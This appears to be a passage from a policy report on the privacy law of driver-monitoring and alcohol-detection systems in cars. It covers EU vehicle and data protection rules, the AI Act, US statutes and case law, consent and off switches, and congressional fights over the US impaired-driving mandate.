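Images are the most intrusive data in this chain and also the hardest to store. At one megapixel and one byte per pixel, the camera would produce about 108 gigabytes an hour before compression. Gaze vectors of 12 bytes each would take up about 1.3 megabytes an hour, so a year of driving (300 hours) would fit in less than 400 megabytes. A manufacturer that promises only to delete images could therefore still keep the gaze data, which would be the easiest to store and transmit.

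The European Commission's technical rules also let manufacturers adapt the distraction warning to "previous events" and the driver's behaviour, so the system can keep information about a glance after it ends. Keeping a count of glances until the end of the trip seems compatible with Article 6(3) if the warning uses it. Keeping a profile between trips is harder to justify, because the car would have to recognise the driver, and the Commission forbids the distraction system to identify anyone.

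### A fault log, a crash and a second use of the camera

The Commission's rules require a car to retain certain faults and display them at every start-up until someone repairs them. Inspectors must also be able to check the system's functioning and software through an electronic interface. If the car also sends its manufacturer a fault log over the mobile network each night, an entry such as "camera failed" should be lawful because it describes equipment, but attaching a picture of the driver would not be.

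A log entry such as "Eyes not detectable for 40 minutes" might result from a dirty lens, sunglasses or a driver's facial palsy. It could therefore reveal a medical condition, and it could be linked to a person through the car's registration. A monthly total of camera errors, without times or places, would give engineers most of the information they need and reveal much less about the driver.

Immediate deletion prevents manufacturers from using customers' cars to find out how often the warnings are wrong. The Commission must report by 7 July 2027 on whether the safety systems work as intended, and for these two warnings it will have to rely mostly on surveys, complaints and trials with volunteers. Losing this evidence about false alarms is reasonable for a system that only sounds an alert, but would be more serious for one that can stop a car.

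Article 6(4) also requires a separate event data recorder, which stores data from shortly before, during and immediately after a collision. The data include speed, braking and "the state and rate of activation of all its safety systems". Taken literally, that wording covers whether the distraction warning was switched off or sounding at impact. The recorder could then store the warning's status while the camera system deleted the gaze data. Because the warning normally sounds only after a long look down, a record that it was sounding would by itself be strong evidence of distraction.

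In the EU, the recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner. National authorities may have the data only for accident research and analysis. These rules should prevent a searchable database of drivers, but they protect drivers less once the police have the car, since the police then know whose recorder they are reading. The wording suggests that the police should not use the data to prove guilt, though a court might accept reconstructing a single crash as "analysis".

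The rules protect drivers least when a second feature uses the same camera, for example to recognise the driver and adjust the seat. Article 6(3) applies to the warning systems, and the ban on identification covers only what the distraction system does. The seat feature may not reuse an image taken for the warning, but it can take its own a thirtieth of a second later and store a template of the driver's face, provided it complies with the GDPR.

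The strict protection therefore applies to a function rather than to the camera the driver sees. A rule that covered the camera itself, and kept all its data in the car unless the driver chose otherwise, would be easier to understand and harder to evade.

German data protection officials saw no general breach of privacy law in the new cabin monitoring, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (2026). Their view seems right for the warnings as the law describes them, but it does not settle what manufacturers may do with other features.

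### Personal, biometric and health data

The GDPR protects all personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It gives extra protection to some kinds, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Companies may process these only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

| Data | Personal? | Biometric under the GDPR? | Health data? |
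|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the driver's face | Yes | Only if software processes it in a way that can identify the driver | Usually not |
| Gaze vector | Yes, if someone can link it to the driver | Not on its own | Usually not |
| Face template for recognising the driver | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Drowsiness score | Yes | No | Arguable |
| BAC estimate | Yes | No | Probably |

A recital to the EU's General Safety Regulation, in the corrected text from the European Union (2024), gives information about a driver's drowsiness or distraction as an example of personal data. A gaze vector with no link to a car or a time could belong to anyone, but a car's records can usually be traced to its owner.

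Data are biometric only if they result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A single gaze vector cannot identify someone, but a long recording of eye movements might, because people's patterns differ. Storing gaze data could therefore make them biometric.

The annex to the European Commission's drowsiness rule bans "biometric information, including facial recognition" in normal operation, but elsewhere the rule lets manufacturers add physiological measurements. The two provisions are consistent only if "biometric" refers to identification, which is how the later distraction rule defines it.

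A BAC estimate is the most sensitive item in the table. The GDPR's recitals describe health data as including information on a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever its source. An alcohol level, even of zero, fits that description. The estimate may also be evidence of an offence, and the GDPR separately restricts the processing of data about offences. If the EU required alcohol detection in every car, lawmakers would need to write the legal basis and the safeguards into the rule.

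### How the AI Act applies

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which could have covered driver monitoring. The Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition does not cover fatigue. *Recital 18*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, gives happiness, anger and shame as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect tired professional drivers to prevent accidents. The Commission's guidelines on banned uses take the same position, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. An employer may therefore use a fatigue monitor in a lorry, but not a camera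 that scores couriers' moods for their manager.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow because every condition must be met at once. Drunkenness is not among the recital's examples, but it resembles fatigue much more than anger. Manoeuvre prediction is less clear, because software that infers from a driver's glances that they are about to change lanes is inferring an intention, which fits the definition on a literal reading.

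The AI Act also defines "biometric data" more broadly than the GDPR. Its definition does not require that the data can identify anyone, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A gaze vector may therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties do not apply directly to a car's safety systems. The Act treats AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product as high-risk, which normally brings duties on risk management, training data and human oversight. But vehicles under type approval are on a separate list (Section B of Annex I), to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. EU lawmakers chose instead to add AI requirements to vehicle law over time.

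Article 11(3) of the General Safety Regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles, including rules for the monitors that check whether a driver can take back control. This does not extend to the drowsiness and distraction warnings, because their rules are based on a different article.

The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), high-risk AI in Section B products is still subject only to the classification rule and a short list of other articles. The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for convenience or user assistance. This probably excludes face recognition that adjusts the seat, but a distraction warning still qualifies because its purpose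 is to prevent injury.

A new Article 4a allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. This could help a manufacturer check whether its monitor works for drivers with a facial palsy. But Article 4a is not among the few provisions that apply to Section B products, an omission that seems unintended. A manufacturer of a high-risk safety component therefore apparently cannot rely on it and must find a legal basis in the GDPR, which the amendments leave largely unchanged.

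### The American patchwork

Section 24220 does not limit what a car may record or who may see it. In its 2024 notice, NHTSA asked whether it should prohibit cameras from recording certain kinds of imagery, how to weigh accuracy against privacy, and whether a car should record data when it allows a driver to retest. The agency also planned to decide whether to publish a privacy impact assessment alongside a proposed rule, so any detailed analysis would come only with a proposal.

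NHTSA could write a limit like the EU's into the standard. Until it does, four kinds of law matter.

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes data in a crash recorder the property of the car's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. Anyone else needs their consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research that doesn't identify the owner. The Act uses NHTSA's definition of an event data recorder, which covers data on how the vehicle moved around the time of a crash and excludes audio and video. Cabin video is therefore outside the Act, and a stored blood-alcohol reading probably is too.

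Crash recorders can still reveal a good deal about the driver without a camera. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. If a car held a steady speed for those 20 seconds and hit a stationary lorry without braking, the recording would suggest that the driver was inattentive.

A 2023 California law requires manufacturers to tell buyers when a new car has a cabin camera. Nobody may sell the camera's images or use them for advertising, and sharing them or keeping them outside the car generally requires the user's consent. The law is the closest American counterpart to the EU rule, but it covers only images and video, so a company could delete the footage and keep drowsiness scores without breaching it.

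General privacy statutes in about twenty states fill some of that gap, typically by letting residents see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Most do little to protect data that never leaves the car, since they regulate what companies hold. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 gives stronger protection to health information, including measurements of bodily functions. A BAC estimate that reached a manufacturer's server would plausibly qualify.

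The most important precedent is a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC alleged that General Motors (GM) and its OnStar subsidiary collected drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices. According to the FTC, many drivers enrolled in the data-collection feature without understanding this.

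The FTC announced a settlement with GM in January 2025 and made it final a year later. GM may not give location or driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years it must get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing most data from their cars, and it must let them obtain and delete the data it holds.

The case did not involve cabin cameras, but the commercial incentive to share their data would be stronger. A record of how often someone drives drowsy or fails an alcohol check would predict insurance claims better than a record of hard braking, which can be the right response to another driver's mistake. The order binds only GM, so regulators would have to bring a separate case to impose the same terms on a competitor with the same business.

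Other gaps concern people who share a car. *On the Road to Risk*, by the US privacy group EPIC, warns that connected cars pose greater risks to targets of domestic violence, because an abuser with access to the car's account may be able to follow its movements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389*, a vehicle safety bill dated 19 May 2026, includes a Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act, with sections on requests about connected vehicle services, notices to consumers and enforcement. No heading in the bill's table of contents mentions the privacy of cabin data.

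Many trucking companies also install their own driver-facing cameras, which store video by design. Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns that differing state laws on wiretapping, biometrics and notice expose these companies to considerable legal risk. A closed loop in the truck's own warning system would not limit the employer's camera.

### Police, courts and insurers

How easily the police can obtain a reading depends largely on where it is stored. If it is in the car, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches apply. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search a phone they have seized, but an older exception lets them search a car without one if they have probable cause. Courts have disagreed about crash recorders. A California appeals court held in 2013 that a driver had no privacy interest in recorded speed and braking, but a Florida appeals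 court in 2017 and Georgia's Supreme Court in 2019 held that police should have obtained a warrant. The argument for a warrant is stronger for a record of a driver's eyes or alcohol level, which is more intimate than speed.

Police can sometimes get data more easily from a manufacturer's server than from the car. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term location records held by a phone company, but it called the ruling narrow. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported in 2024 that eight carmakers, including Toyota, Volkswagen and BMW, would hand over location data in response to a subpoena, which does not require a judge to find probable cause. Section 24220 would not prevent carmakers from handing over alcohol readings in the same way.

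In a civil case, the other side can demand relevant data from the driver or the manufacturer, and anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant data they have. An injured pedestrian's lawyer would ask for records of the driver's drowsiness warnings.

Insurers have more ways to get data. They can offer a discount to customers who agree to monitoring, request data while investigating a claim, or buy it, as they did with GM's data. The Driver Privacy Act limits access to data in the crash recorder, but not to the same data when another system sends it to a server.

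If the car stores nothing, most of these ways of getting cabin data don't work, because a warrant or subpoena can only obtain data that exist. Police might instead ask a company to watch a driver live, which is possible only if the system has an outside connection. In 2003 a federal appeals court refused to make the operator of an in-car assistance service help the FBI eavesdrop on a car's occupants, because doing so would have disabled the emergency service. The ruling left open whether a less disruptive method would be allowed.

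Without cabin data, the police would lose little in ordinary cases, since an officer who reaches the scene in time can use a breath test that courts already accept. They would lose more after a hit-and-run, when the driver may be found sober the next day. Advocates of the mandate seem willing to accept this, as MADD has said police should not use data from the systems.

Deletion can also hurt drivers, because someone whose car wrongly refused to start could not show the deleted reading to the manufacturer or to an employer who suspected them of drinking. The best solution would be a short record that stays in the car, contains no images or locations, and is available only to the driver, who could erase it. A court could still order a driver to preserve the record, so it should expire after a few days unless the driver saves it.

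The same approach would suit the emergency override. IIHS wants the car to log the time and place of each use. Logging only that the override was used would deter less abuse, but it would not record the movements of people fleeing an attacker.

### Cybersecurity

Cabin data also needs protection from people who ignore privacy rules. The General Safety Regulation requires vehicles to be protected against cyberattacks. UN Regulation 155 sets out the details and requires manufacturers to show that they identify and manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A companion, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates.

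NHTSA has only voluntary guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. In its notice, it asked which security controls an impaired-driving standard should include and whether the technology would create new weaknesses in modern cars. The technology probably would create them. An attacker could annoy a driver with a false distraction warning, or stop thousands of people from driving at once by falsifying alcohol readings across a model line.

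Keeping the detector off the network would greatly reduce both that danger and the privacy risk, but engineers also want to correct a faulty detector remotely, as Tesla did with its Autopilot recall. A standard could let the detector receive signed software but not send out readings, so that the manufacturer could repair the system without being able to see who had failed a test.

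## Consent, refusal and switching the system off

EU law requires drowsiness and distraction warnings whether or not the driver agrees to monitoring, and section 24220 does not make impaired-driver detection depend on the driver's agreement either. Drivers have some choices, but these are easily mistaken for consent.

| | What happens | What the driver can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Consent as a legal ground | The driver freely agrees to one particular use of their data | That use, without losing the car |
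| Accepting terms at purchase | The buyer signs a contract or taps "accept" | Often nothing, short of giving up the car or the service |
| Notice without choice | A manual or a screen tells the driver about the sensor | Nothing |
| An off switch | The driver silences or stops the system | The warning or the monitoring, usually until the next start |

Consent to a system or to a use of the driver's data is separate from the ability to switch off the system or its camera, and a driver may have one without the other. In the GM case, the FTC alleged that drivers did not understand their enrolment, and enrolment of that kind would not count as consent under EU law.

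### Why the EU warnings do not need consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to process personal data, such as consent or compliance with a legal obligation. The General Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to fit both warnings, so they can rely on that obligation for the processing involved. Asking the driver for consent would be misleading, because the manufacturer could not accept a refusal.

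The closest official precedent is eCall, the system that automatically phones the emergency services after a serious crash. *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's national privacy regulators, conclude that the eCall law overrides the need for consent because drivers have no free choice. Drivers also lose the right to object to the processing. The same reasoning fits the two warnings, although the board did not apply it to the drowsiness rule, which the European Commission adopted a month after the guidelines.

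The guidelines also treat processing as the driver's own personal activity, outside the GDPR, if the data never leave the car. One example is a sound that warns drivers who stray over a white line. On this view the warnings need no legal ground, though manufacturers must still design them with privacy in mind. Legal obligation seems the safer basis, because it is odd to call monitoring the driver's personal activity when the law imposes it and the driver may be unable to stop it.

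A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, treats a connected car like a smartphone. Anyone who stores information in it or reads information from it generally needs the user's prior consent. The directive makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for providing an online service that the user requested, but not for safety. The consent rule has little effect on a warning that works entirely inside the car, since nobody outside reads the data. However, a manufacturer that wanted to collect alcohol readings from the car would generally need the user's consent.

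DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology industry association, complained that outside the case studies, the draft guidelines repeated general GDPR concepts without applying them enough to cars. That criticism is still fair for driver monitoring, because the final version's case studies cover insurance, parking, eCall, crash research and car theft, but not a camera that watches the driver.

A manufacturer can rely on legal obligation as its ground for processing data only for what the law requires. The Commission allows but does not require manufacturers to add their own warnings, such as one for a driver who is lost in thought. A manufacturer that processed data outside the car for such a warning would need another legal ground, usually consent.

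### When the manufacturer wants the images for something else

Companies can sometimes reuse personal data for a purpose compatible with the original one, but the EDPB rules this out for data read from a connected car. A manufacturer that wants to reuse pictures of drivers to train the next version of its software needs fresh consent or a specific law allowing it. Likewise, it cannot pass data collected for maintenance to a motor insurer without asking the user again.

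The ban on keeping or sharing data collected for the warnings has no exception for consent, so the manufacturer cannot keep or share those images even if the driver gives fresh consent. It could seek consent only for images taken separately by another function.

Consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give, and the manufacturer cannot make it part of the contract to buy or lease the car. EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a short guide for companies, adds that a user who refuses data collection must still be able to buy and drive the vehicle. A start-up screen that blocked the car until the driver tapped "accept" would therefore not meet these conditions. A manufacturer that uses face recognition to unlock the car or load a driver's profile must also offer an alternative, such as a key or PIN.

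### What a driver can switch off

The General Safety Regulation has off-switch rules for some safety systems but not for the drowsiness and distraction warnings. The off-switch rules for those two warnings are in the Commission's technical rules.

| System | What the driver can turn off | How many steps | When it comes back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | Only the alerts, and only if the manufacturer allows it | No minimum | At the next start, with a possible short delay |
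| Distraction warning | The alerts or the whole system, as the manufacturer chooses | No minimum | At the next start |
| Speed assistance | The whole system | Not specified in the regulation | At the next start |
| Emergency braking and lane keeping | Each system, one at a time | A sequence of actions | At the next start |
| Event data recorder | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Drivers have a right to an off switch for distraction warnings but not for drowsiness warnings. If a manufacturer lets drivers switch off drowsiness warnings, turning them back on must not take more actions than turning them off. The European Commission set no minimum number of actions for switching off either warning, so a single press can be enough, whereas switching off emergency braking takes several.

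The drowsiness rule seems to undermine its own ban on drivers deactivating the system, because it allows the system to deactivate itself when the driver has silenced the alerts. The difference between silencing the alerts and deactivating the system matters little for safety, since a monitor that cannot alert the driver does not help them.

For the distraction warning, the manufacturer can offer a switch that silences the alerts but leaves the camera running. Drivers can always stop the beeping, but they may have no way to turn off the camera, which matters more for privacy.

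The distraction warning must come back on every time someone switches on the car. The manufacturer may delay the drowsiness warning's reset until someone has opened the driver's door or the car has been off for a set time of no more than 15 minutes. With such a delay, a driver who had turned off the drowsiness warning and then stopped the engine at a level crossing could drive on without it.

### How many drivers use the switch

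The best counts of how often drivers switch a system off come from an older one, the lane departure warning. University of Michigan researchers, working with General Motors and NHTSA, followed almost 2,000 cars for a year and found in 2016 that the warning was off about half the time. IIHS researchers checked cars brought to dealers' service centres and found lane systems on in 51 percent of them, compared with 93 percent for front crash prevention systems. A later IIHS check found lane systems on in 87 percent.

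Annoyance seems to explain much of this. Lane warnings sound often, usually when the driver is in no danger, while collision alerts are rare. In the Michigan study, drivers whose seats vibrated kept the lane warning on more than those who heard beeps. The later improvement suggests that drivers will accept a well-designed warning.

These results may not carry over to the EU's warnings, but early reactions are not encouraging. ntv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported that testers of the new cars found the beeping annoying. The IIHS method would not work for these warnings, because they turn back on every time the car starts, so a mechanic would always find them on. Researchers would have to record, with drivers' permission, what they do during ordinary trips.

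Because of the reset, drivers who dislike the alerts have to switch them off on every trip, which should keep use higher than it was for the early lane warnings. But some drivers will do this through a menu after setting off, which means looking down at a screen.

### An off switch for an alcohol lockout

An off switch makes sense for a warning because the driver can still judge, at least roughly, whether the warning is useful. It makes less sense for a lockout, which has to work when alcohol has impaired the driver's judgement.

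An ordinary off switch would also be hard to reconcile with the "prevent or limit" requirement in section 24220. If half of drunk drivers turned the system off, as half of drivers once did with lane warnings, it would save about 5,100 lives a year instead of the 10,158 that IIHS estimates. The number saved would probably be even lower, because the heaviest drinkers have the strongest reason to turn it off.

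The car could offer the off switch only to a driver who had just passed an alcohol check. The setting would have to reset at each start, because otherwise the owner could switch the detector off while sober and drive drunk days later. Drivers couldn't use the switch to skip the check before departure, but a sober driver could use it to turn off the camera for the rest of the trip. That would be a reasonable privacy option for a system that relies mainly on a breath or touch test.

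Letting drivers choose the method would be better still. A driver who did not want a camera to analyze their face could use a touch sensor instead, just as European drivers must have an alternative to face recognition. The car would still check every driver, but drivers would have some control over how. This would cost more, since each car would need two kinds of sensor.

If NHTSA used its general powers to require only warnings for drowsiness and distraction, it could let drivers switch the warnings off, as European rules do. With or without an off switch, federal law would still let owners disable the hardware themselves.

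### People who never signed anything

Most of these rules are written for buyers who drive their own cars. The EDPB warns that companies might inform only the owner, and that it is hard to get consent from people who drive second-hand, leased, rented or borrowed vehicles.

Someone who borrows a car gets the EU warnings in their default state, even if the owner silences them on every trip. The only exception is the short interval that the drowsiness rule allows. The owner's consent to an optional feature does not cover the borrower's data. The board recommends driver profiles with their own privacy settings, but these help only if the car prompts the driver to identify themselves. If the car has an alcohol lockout, a borrower who has not read the manual might not know that an emergency override exists.

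A renter signs an agreement with the rental company, not the manufacturer. The ban on tying consent to a purchase or lease should logically extend to a rental, so a clause in that agreement would not authorise the manufacturer to collect images. In its 2026 guide, the board also asks for a simple way to delete a car's personal data from the dashboard, which should stop the next customer from seeing the last one's journeys.

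A passenger has no contract and usually no access to the settings, yet may appear in every picture. The EU's distraction rule protects passengers by forbidding the system to identify any occupant. American passengers have no general equivalent of this protection. Passengers who don't want to be filmed can only decline the lift, which a child or a patient may be unable to do.

When the driver is a teenager, a parent as well as the manufacturer may choose the settings. General Motors already sells cars with a Teen Driver setting, which ties certain restrictions to a particular key and stops the driver from turning off some safety features. A parent could reasonably lock a drowsiness warning on in the same way. Sending the parent a record of every glance would be much more intrusive, but section 24220 does not prevent it.

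Employees have the least freedom to refuse monitoring. The European guidelines leave company cars to national labour law, and European regulators generally doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer. The two required warnings work the same way in a company van as in a private car, but an employer's own camera needs a separate justification. Vice reported in 2021 that drivers for Amazon's delivery contractors in the United States had to sign a biometric consent form for the cameras in their vans or lose their jobs.

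### Truck cameras and Illinois's biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 comes closer than any other American law to requiring real consent. It bars private companies from collecting biometric data, such as a scan of someone's face geometry, without telling them in writing and getting a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass.

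For employees, however, the Act accepts a release signed "as a condition of employment". A form like the one Amazon's contractors used could therefore be valid in Illinois, though European regulators would probably not accept it as free consent. Most of the truck lawsuits involve companies that allegedly got no release.

Truck drivers have sued camera makers as well as their own employers. In 2022 federal judges in Illinois refused to dismiss claims against Samsara and Lytx, whose cab cameras use software to analyse drivers. Those rulings decided only that the drivers had a plausible case. Lytx settled in 2025 for a reported $4.25 million without a trial on whether its software scanned face geometry as the Act defines it.

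In the one large jury verdict for truck drivers, a Chicago jury found in 2022 that the railway BNSF had violated the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act 45,600 times by scanning drivers' fingerprints at its yards. The court awarded $228 million. The judge later set the award aside so that a jury could decide the damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

In 2024, Illinois amended its biometric privacy law to allow only one recovery per person for repeated scans by the same method. Under an earlier court ruling, every scan was a separate violation, so a driver whose truck scanned their face ten times a day for 250 days could in theory have claimed $2.5 million, compared with $1,000 under the amended law.

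Two other rulings suggest that a well-designed driver monitor could avoid the Act. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court dismissed a case over Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking because the data stayed on the user's device and the feature was optional. A closed-loop car also keeps its data on board, but a driver cannot decline a compulsory sensor. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California held that face data that cannot identify anyone fall outside the Act. If Illinois courts agree, the Act would not cover software that only measures where the eyes are pointing. Face recognition used to load the driver's seat position would still need a release.

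### Congress and cameras in trucks

Section 24220 calls for sensors in private cars, but Congress has been wary of requiring cameras that face truck drivers. The 2021 infrastructure law also created an apprenticeship programme for drivers under 21 who cross state lines, and required their trucks to have a camera facing the road. The federal trucking regulator also required one facing the driver. In the funding law for 2024, Congress barred the regulator from spending money to enforce that requirement.

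The restriction still has support from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate's appropriations committee approved it again in its transport bill for fiscal 2026, according to TTNews' *Senate Panel OKs 2026 DOT Funding Bill With $927M for FMCSA*. The restriction covers only one programme, and every trucking company remains free to install such cameras itself.

### Is a compulsory sensor an unreasonable search?

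The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. The argument that a required alcohol detector would violate it has four premises:

1. The government is responsible for the test, because federal law puts the detector in the car.
2. Measuring a driver's alcohol level is a search.
3. The car tests everyone, without a warrant or any reason for suspicion.
4. No exception to the usual requirement of suspicion applies.

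*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) weakens the usual argument that the detector involves no government action because a private manufacturer installs it and a private car runs it. The case concerned federal rules under which private railways tested their workers for alcohol and drugs. The Supreme Court treated even the tests that the rules merely permitted as government action, partly because the government had made clear that it wanted access to the results. Section 24220 leaves manufacturers less choice than those railways had, but it does not provide for the government to receive any results.

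That absence is a stronger reply to the second premise. *Skinner* held that a breath test is a search, but there the employer and the government could learn the result. If the reading never leaves the car, no official learns anything, and it is hard to identify anyone who has searched the driver. The reply would fail if the police or NHTSA could routinely obtain the readings, and section 24220 does not rule that out. A closed-loop rule that kept the readings in the car would therefore protect the standard in court as well as drivers' privacy.

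The third premise is plainly true. The dispute over the fourth is about administrative and "special needs" searches, which serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement. The Court upheld the railway tests on this basis, and in 1990 it upheld sobriety checkpoints that briefly stopped every driver. But in 2000 it struck down checkpoints meant to find illegal drugs, and in 2001 it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. A detector that only keeps drunk drivers off the road looks like the sobriety checkpoints, while one that reported them to the police would look more like the hospital's testing.

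Opponents can still rightly point out that a driver meets a checkpoint occasionally but would face the detector on every trip, and that railway workers chose a heavily regulated job. These differences would make the case closer if the government received the data. As long as the readings stay in the car, the argument probably fails at the second premise.

### Does it force drivers to incriminate themselves?

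Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be compelled to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. The argument here is that the reading could prove a crime, that the law compels the driver to supply it, and that supplying it amounts to testifying. The last step is weak because the Supreme Court held in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) that a compelled blood test produces physical evidence, not testimony. Breath, light reflected from a finger and eye movements seem to be physical evidence too.

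The legal analysis would be different for a car that asked the driver questions. In 1990 the Court held that a drunk-driving suspect's answer to a question about the date of his sixth birthday was testimonial, because it revealed what was in his mind. If a car required a driver to explain an emergency before it would move, and stored the answer, a prosecutor using that answer might face a serious Fifth Amendment objection. An override button that asked no questions would avoid the problem.

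Due process may be the better constitutional complaint for a driver whose car repeatedly and wrongly prevents them from driving. The Supreme Court has required a hearing before a state suspends a driving licence, but no official makes the decision when a car locks a driver out. A court might answer that the driver keeps their licence and can use another car. That answer would be more convincing if the rules allowed a quick retest and required faulty detectors to be repaired.

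No court appears to have ruled on any of these objections to section 24220. A judge would probably dismiss a challenge now as premature, because until NHTSA writes a standard, nobody knows which sensor it would require, what the car would do with a reading or who could see that reading.

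## The American mandate: deadlines, votes and the "kill switch" dispute

NHTSA is two years late in writing a standard, so there is none to challenge in court. Members of Congress have tried at least five times to cancel the mandate or cut off its funding. Much of the argument is about a "kill switch", a phrase that does not appear in section 24220.

### How the order became law

Section 24220 grew out of a bill named after the Abbas family of Michigan, a family of five killed by a drunk driver in Kentucky in January 2019. In 2021 senators put a version of it into the infrastructure bill. The Senate passed that bill by 69 to 30, with 19 Republican votes, and the House passed it by 228 to 206, with 13. President Biden signed it on 15 November 2021.

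The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged, so its members had no separate vote on section 24220. Opponents can fairly complain about that, but the House has since voted twice to keep funding the rule.

| Step | Date under the statute | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule | 15 November 2024 | Missed |
| Extension, if the Secretary of Transportation finds that no standard could yet meet the general vehicle safety law | No later than 15 November 2027 | NHTSA's 2026 report mentions the power but sets no new deadline |
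| First report to Congress explaining the delay | 15 November 2024 | Sent on 13 December 2024 |
| Further reports | At least once a year | Second report sent in February 2026, about 14 months after the first |
| Compliance date for new cars | Two to three years after the final rule | None, because there is no rule |
| Report on the obstacles, with recommendations to Congress | If there is still no standard on 15 November 2031 | Not yet due |

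The timetable probably explains why many people believe 2027 cars will have the technology. If NHTSA had issued the rule on time, the compliance date would have fallen between November 2026 and November 2027. *Roy Pushes FISA Amendment to Kill Biden-Era Car Surveillance Mandate* (McKinnon, April 2026) still gave 2027 as the starting year. That is wrong, because manufacturers have no duty until NHTSA issues a final rule, as Consumer Reports explains in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. If NHTSA issued the rule on the last day of the full extension, the compliance date would fall between November 2029 and November 2030.

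Even that now looks optimistic. The January 2024 advance notice drew more than 18,000 comments, just over 3,000 of them unique by NHTSA's count, and the agency was still analysing them two years later. It told Congress in February 2026 that its findings from December 2024 had "not changed materially". Jonathan Morrison, who took over the agency in 2025, had told senators that he meant to make the rule a priority. The statute requires each report to include an anticipated timeline, but NHTSA's timeline section gave no date and listed the remaining work on technology readiness, test procedures, consumer acceptance, cybersecurity and privacy.

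NHTSA still had not proposed a rule in late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate. To meet the November 2027 date, the agency would have to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them in about a year, and the rule would rely on technology that the agency considers unready.

### What a court could do about the delay

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this covers only a specific action the law requires an agency to take. A final rule with a statutory deadline qualifies, so a safety group or a victim's family could probably sue.

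Their chances would depend partly on where they sued. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Denver held that judges must order an agency to act once it misses a fixed statutory deadline. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., weighs several factors, including the risk to human health and what other work the agency would have to put off. In 1991 it refused to enforce a deadline that the Food and Drug Administration had missed, because an order would only have moved one applicant ahead of others in the queue.

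NHTSA could also argue in its defence that its reasons for the delay amount to the finding that allows an extension. The plaintiffs could answer that the agency has never set a new date, so the original deadline stands. The extension would not help NHTSA after 15 November 2027.

The best precedent is the rule on reversing cameras. After a father accidentally killed his two-year-old son while reversing, Congress ordered NHTSA in 2008 to improve drivers' rear view by early 2011. The law let the Transportation Department postpone the deadline, which it did repeatedly. In September 2013 the father and several safety groups asked a federal appeals court to order the government to issue the rule. NHTSA issued it on 31 March 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case.

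A lawsuit might work less well here than it did for reversing cameras. Manufacturers were already selling cars with those, so NHTSA had a working product to write a rule around. A court could order the agency to decide or to produce a schedule, but the rule would still have to be practicable and objective. Carmakers could have a rushed rule struck down if it failed those tests. The most useful result of a lawsuit would probably be a schedule with dates, which the agency's reports have not provided.

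### Five attempts to stop the rule

| When | Sponsor and vehicle | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Thomas Massie's amendment to a transportation funding bill | Bar spending on section 24220 | Failed, 201 to 229 |
| 2025–26 Congress | Scott Perry's No Kill Switches in Cars Act, H.R. 1137 | Repeal the section | Not enacted |
| 22 January 2026 | Massie's amendment to the 2026 funding package | Bar spending on the section | Failed, 164 to 268 |
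| April 2026 | Chip Roy's amendment to a surveillance bill | Repeal the section | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Amendment by Michael Cloud, Celeste Maloy and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez to the 2027 transportation funding bill | Block funding for the rule, but allow a study | Adopted in committee; not law |

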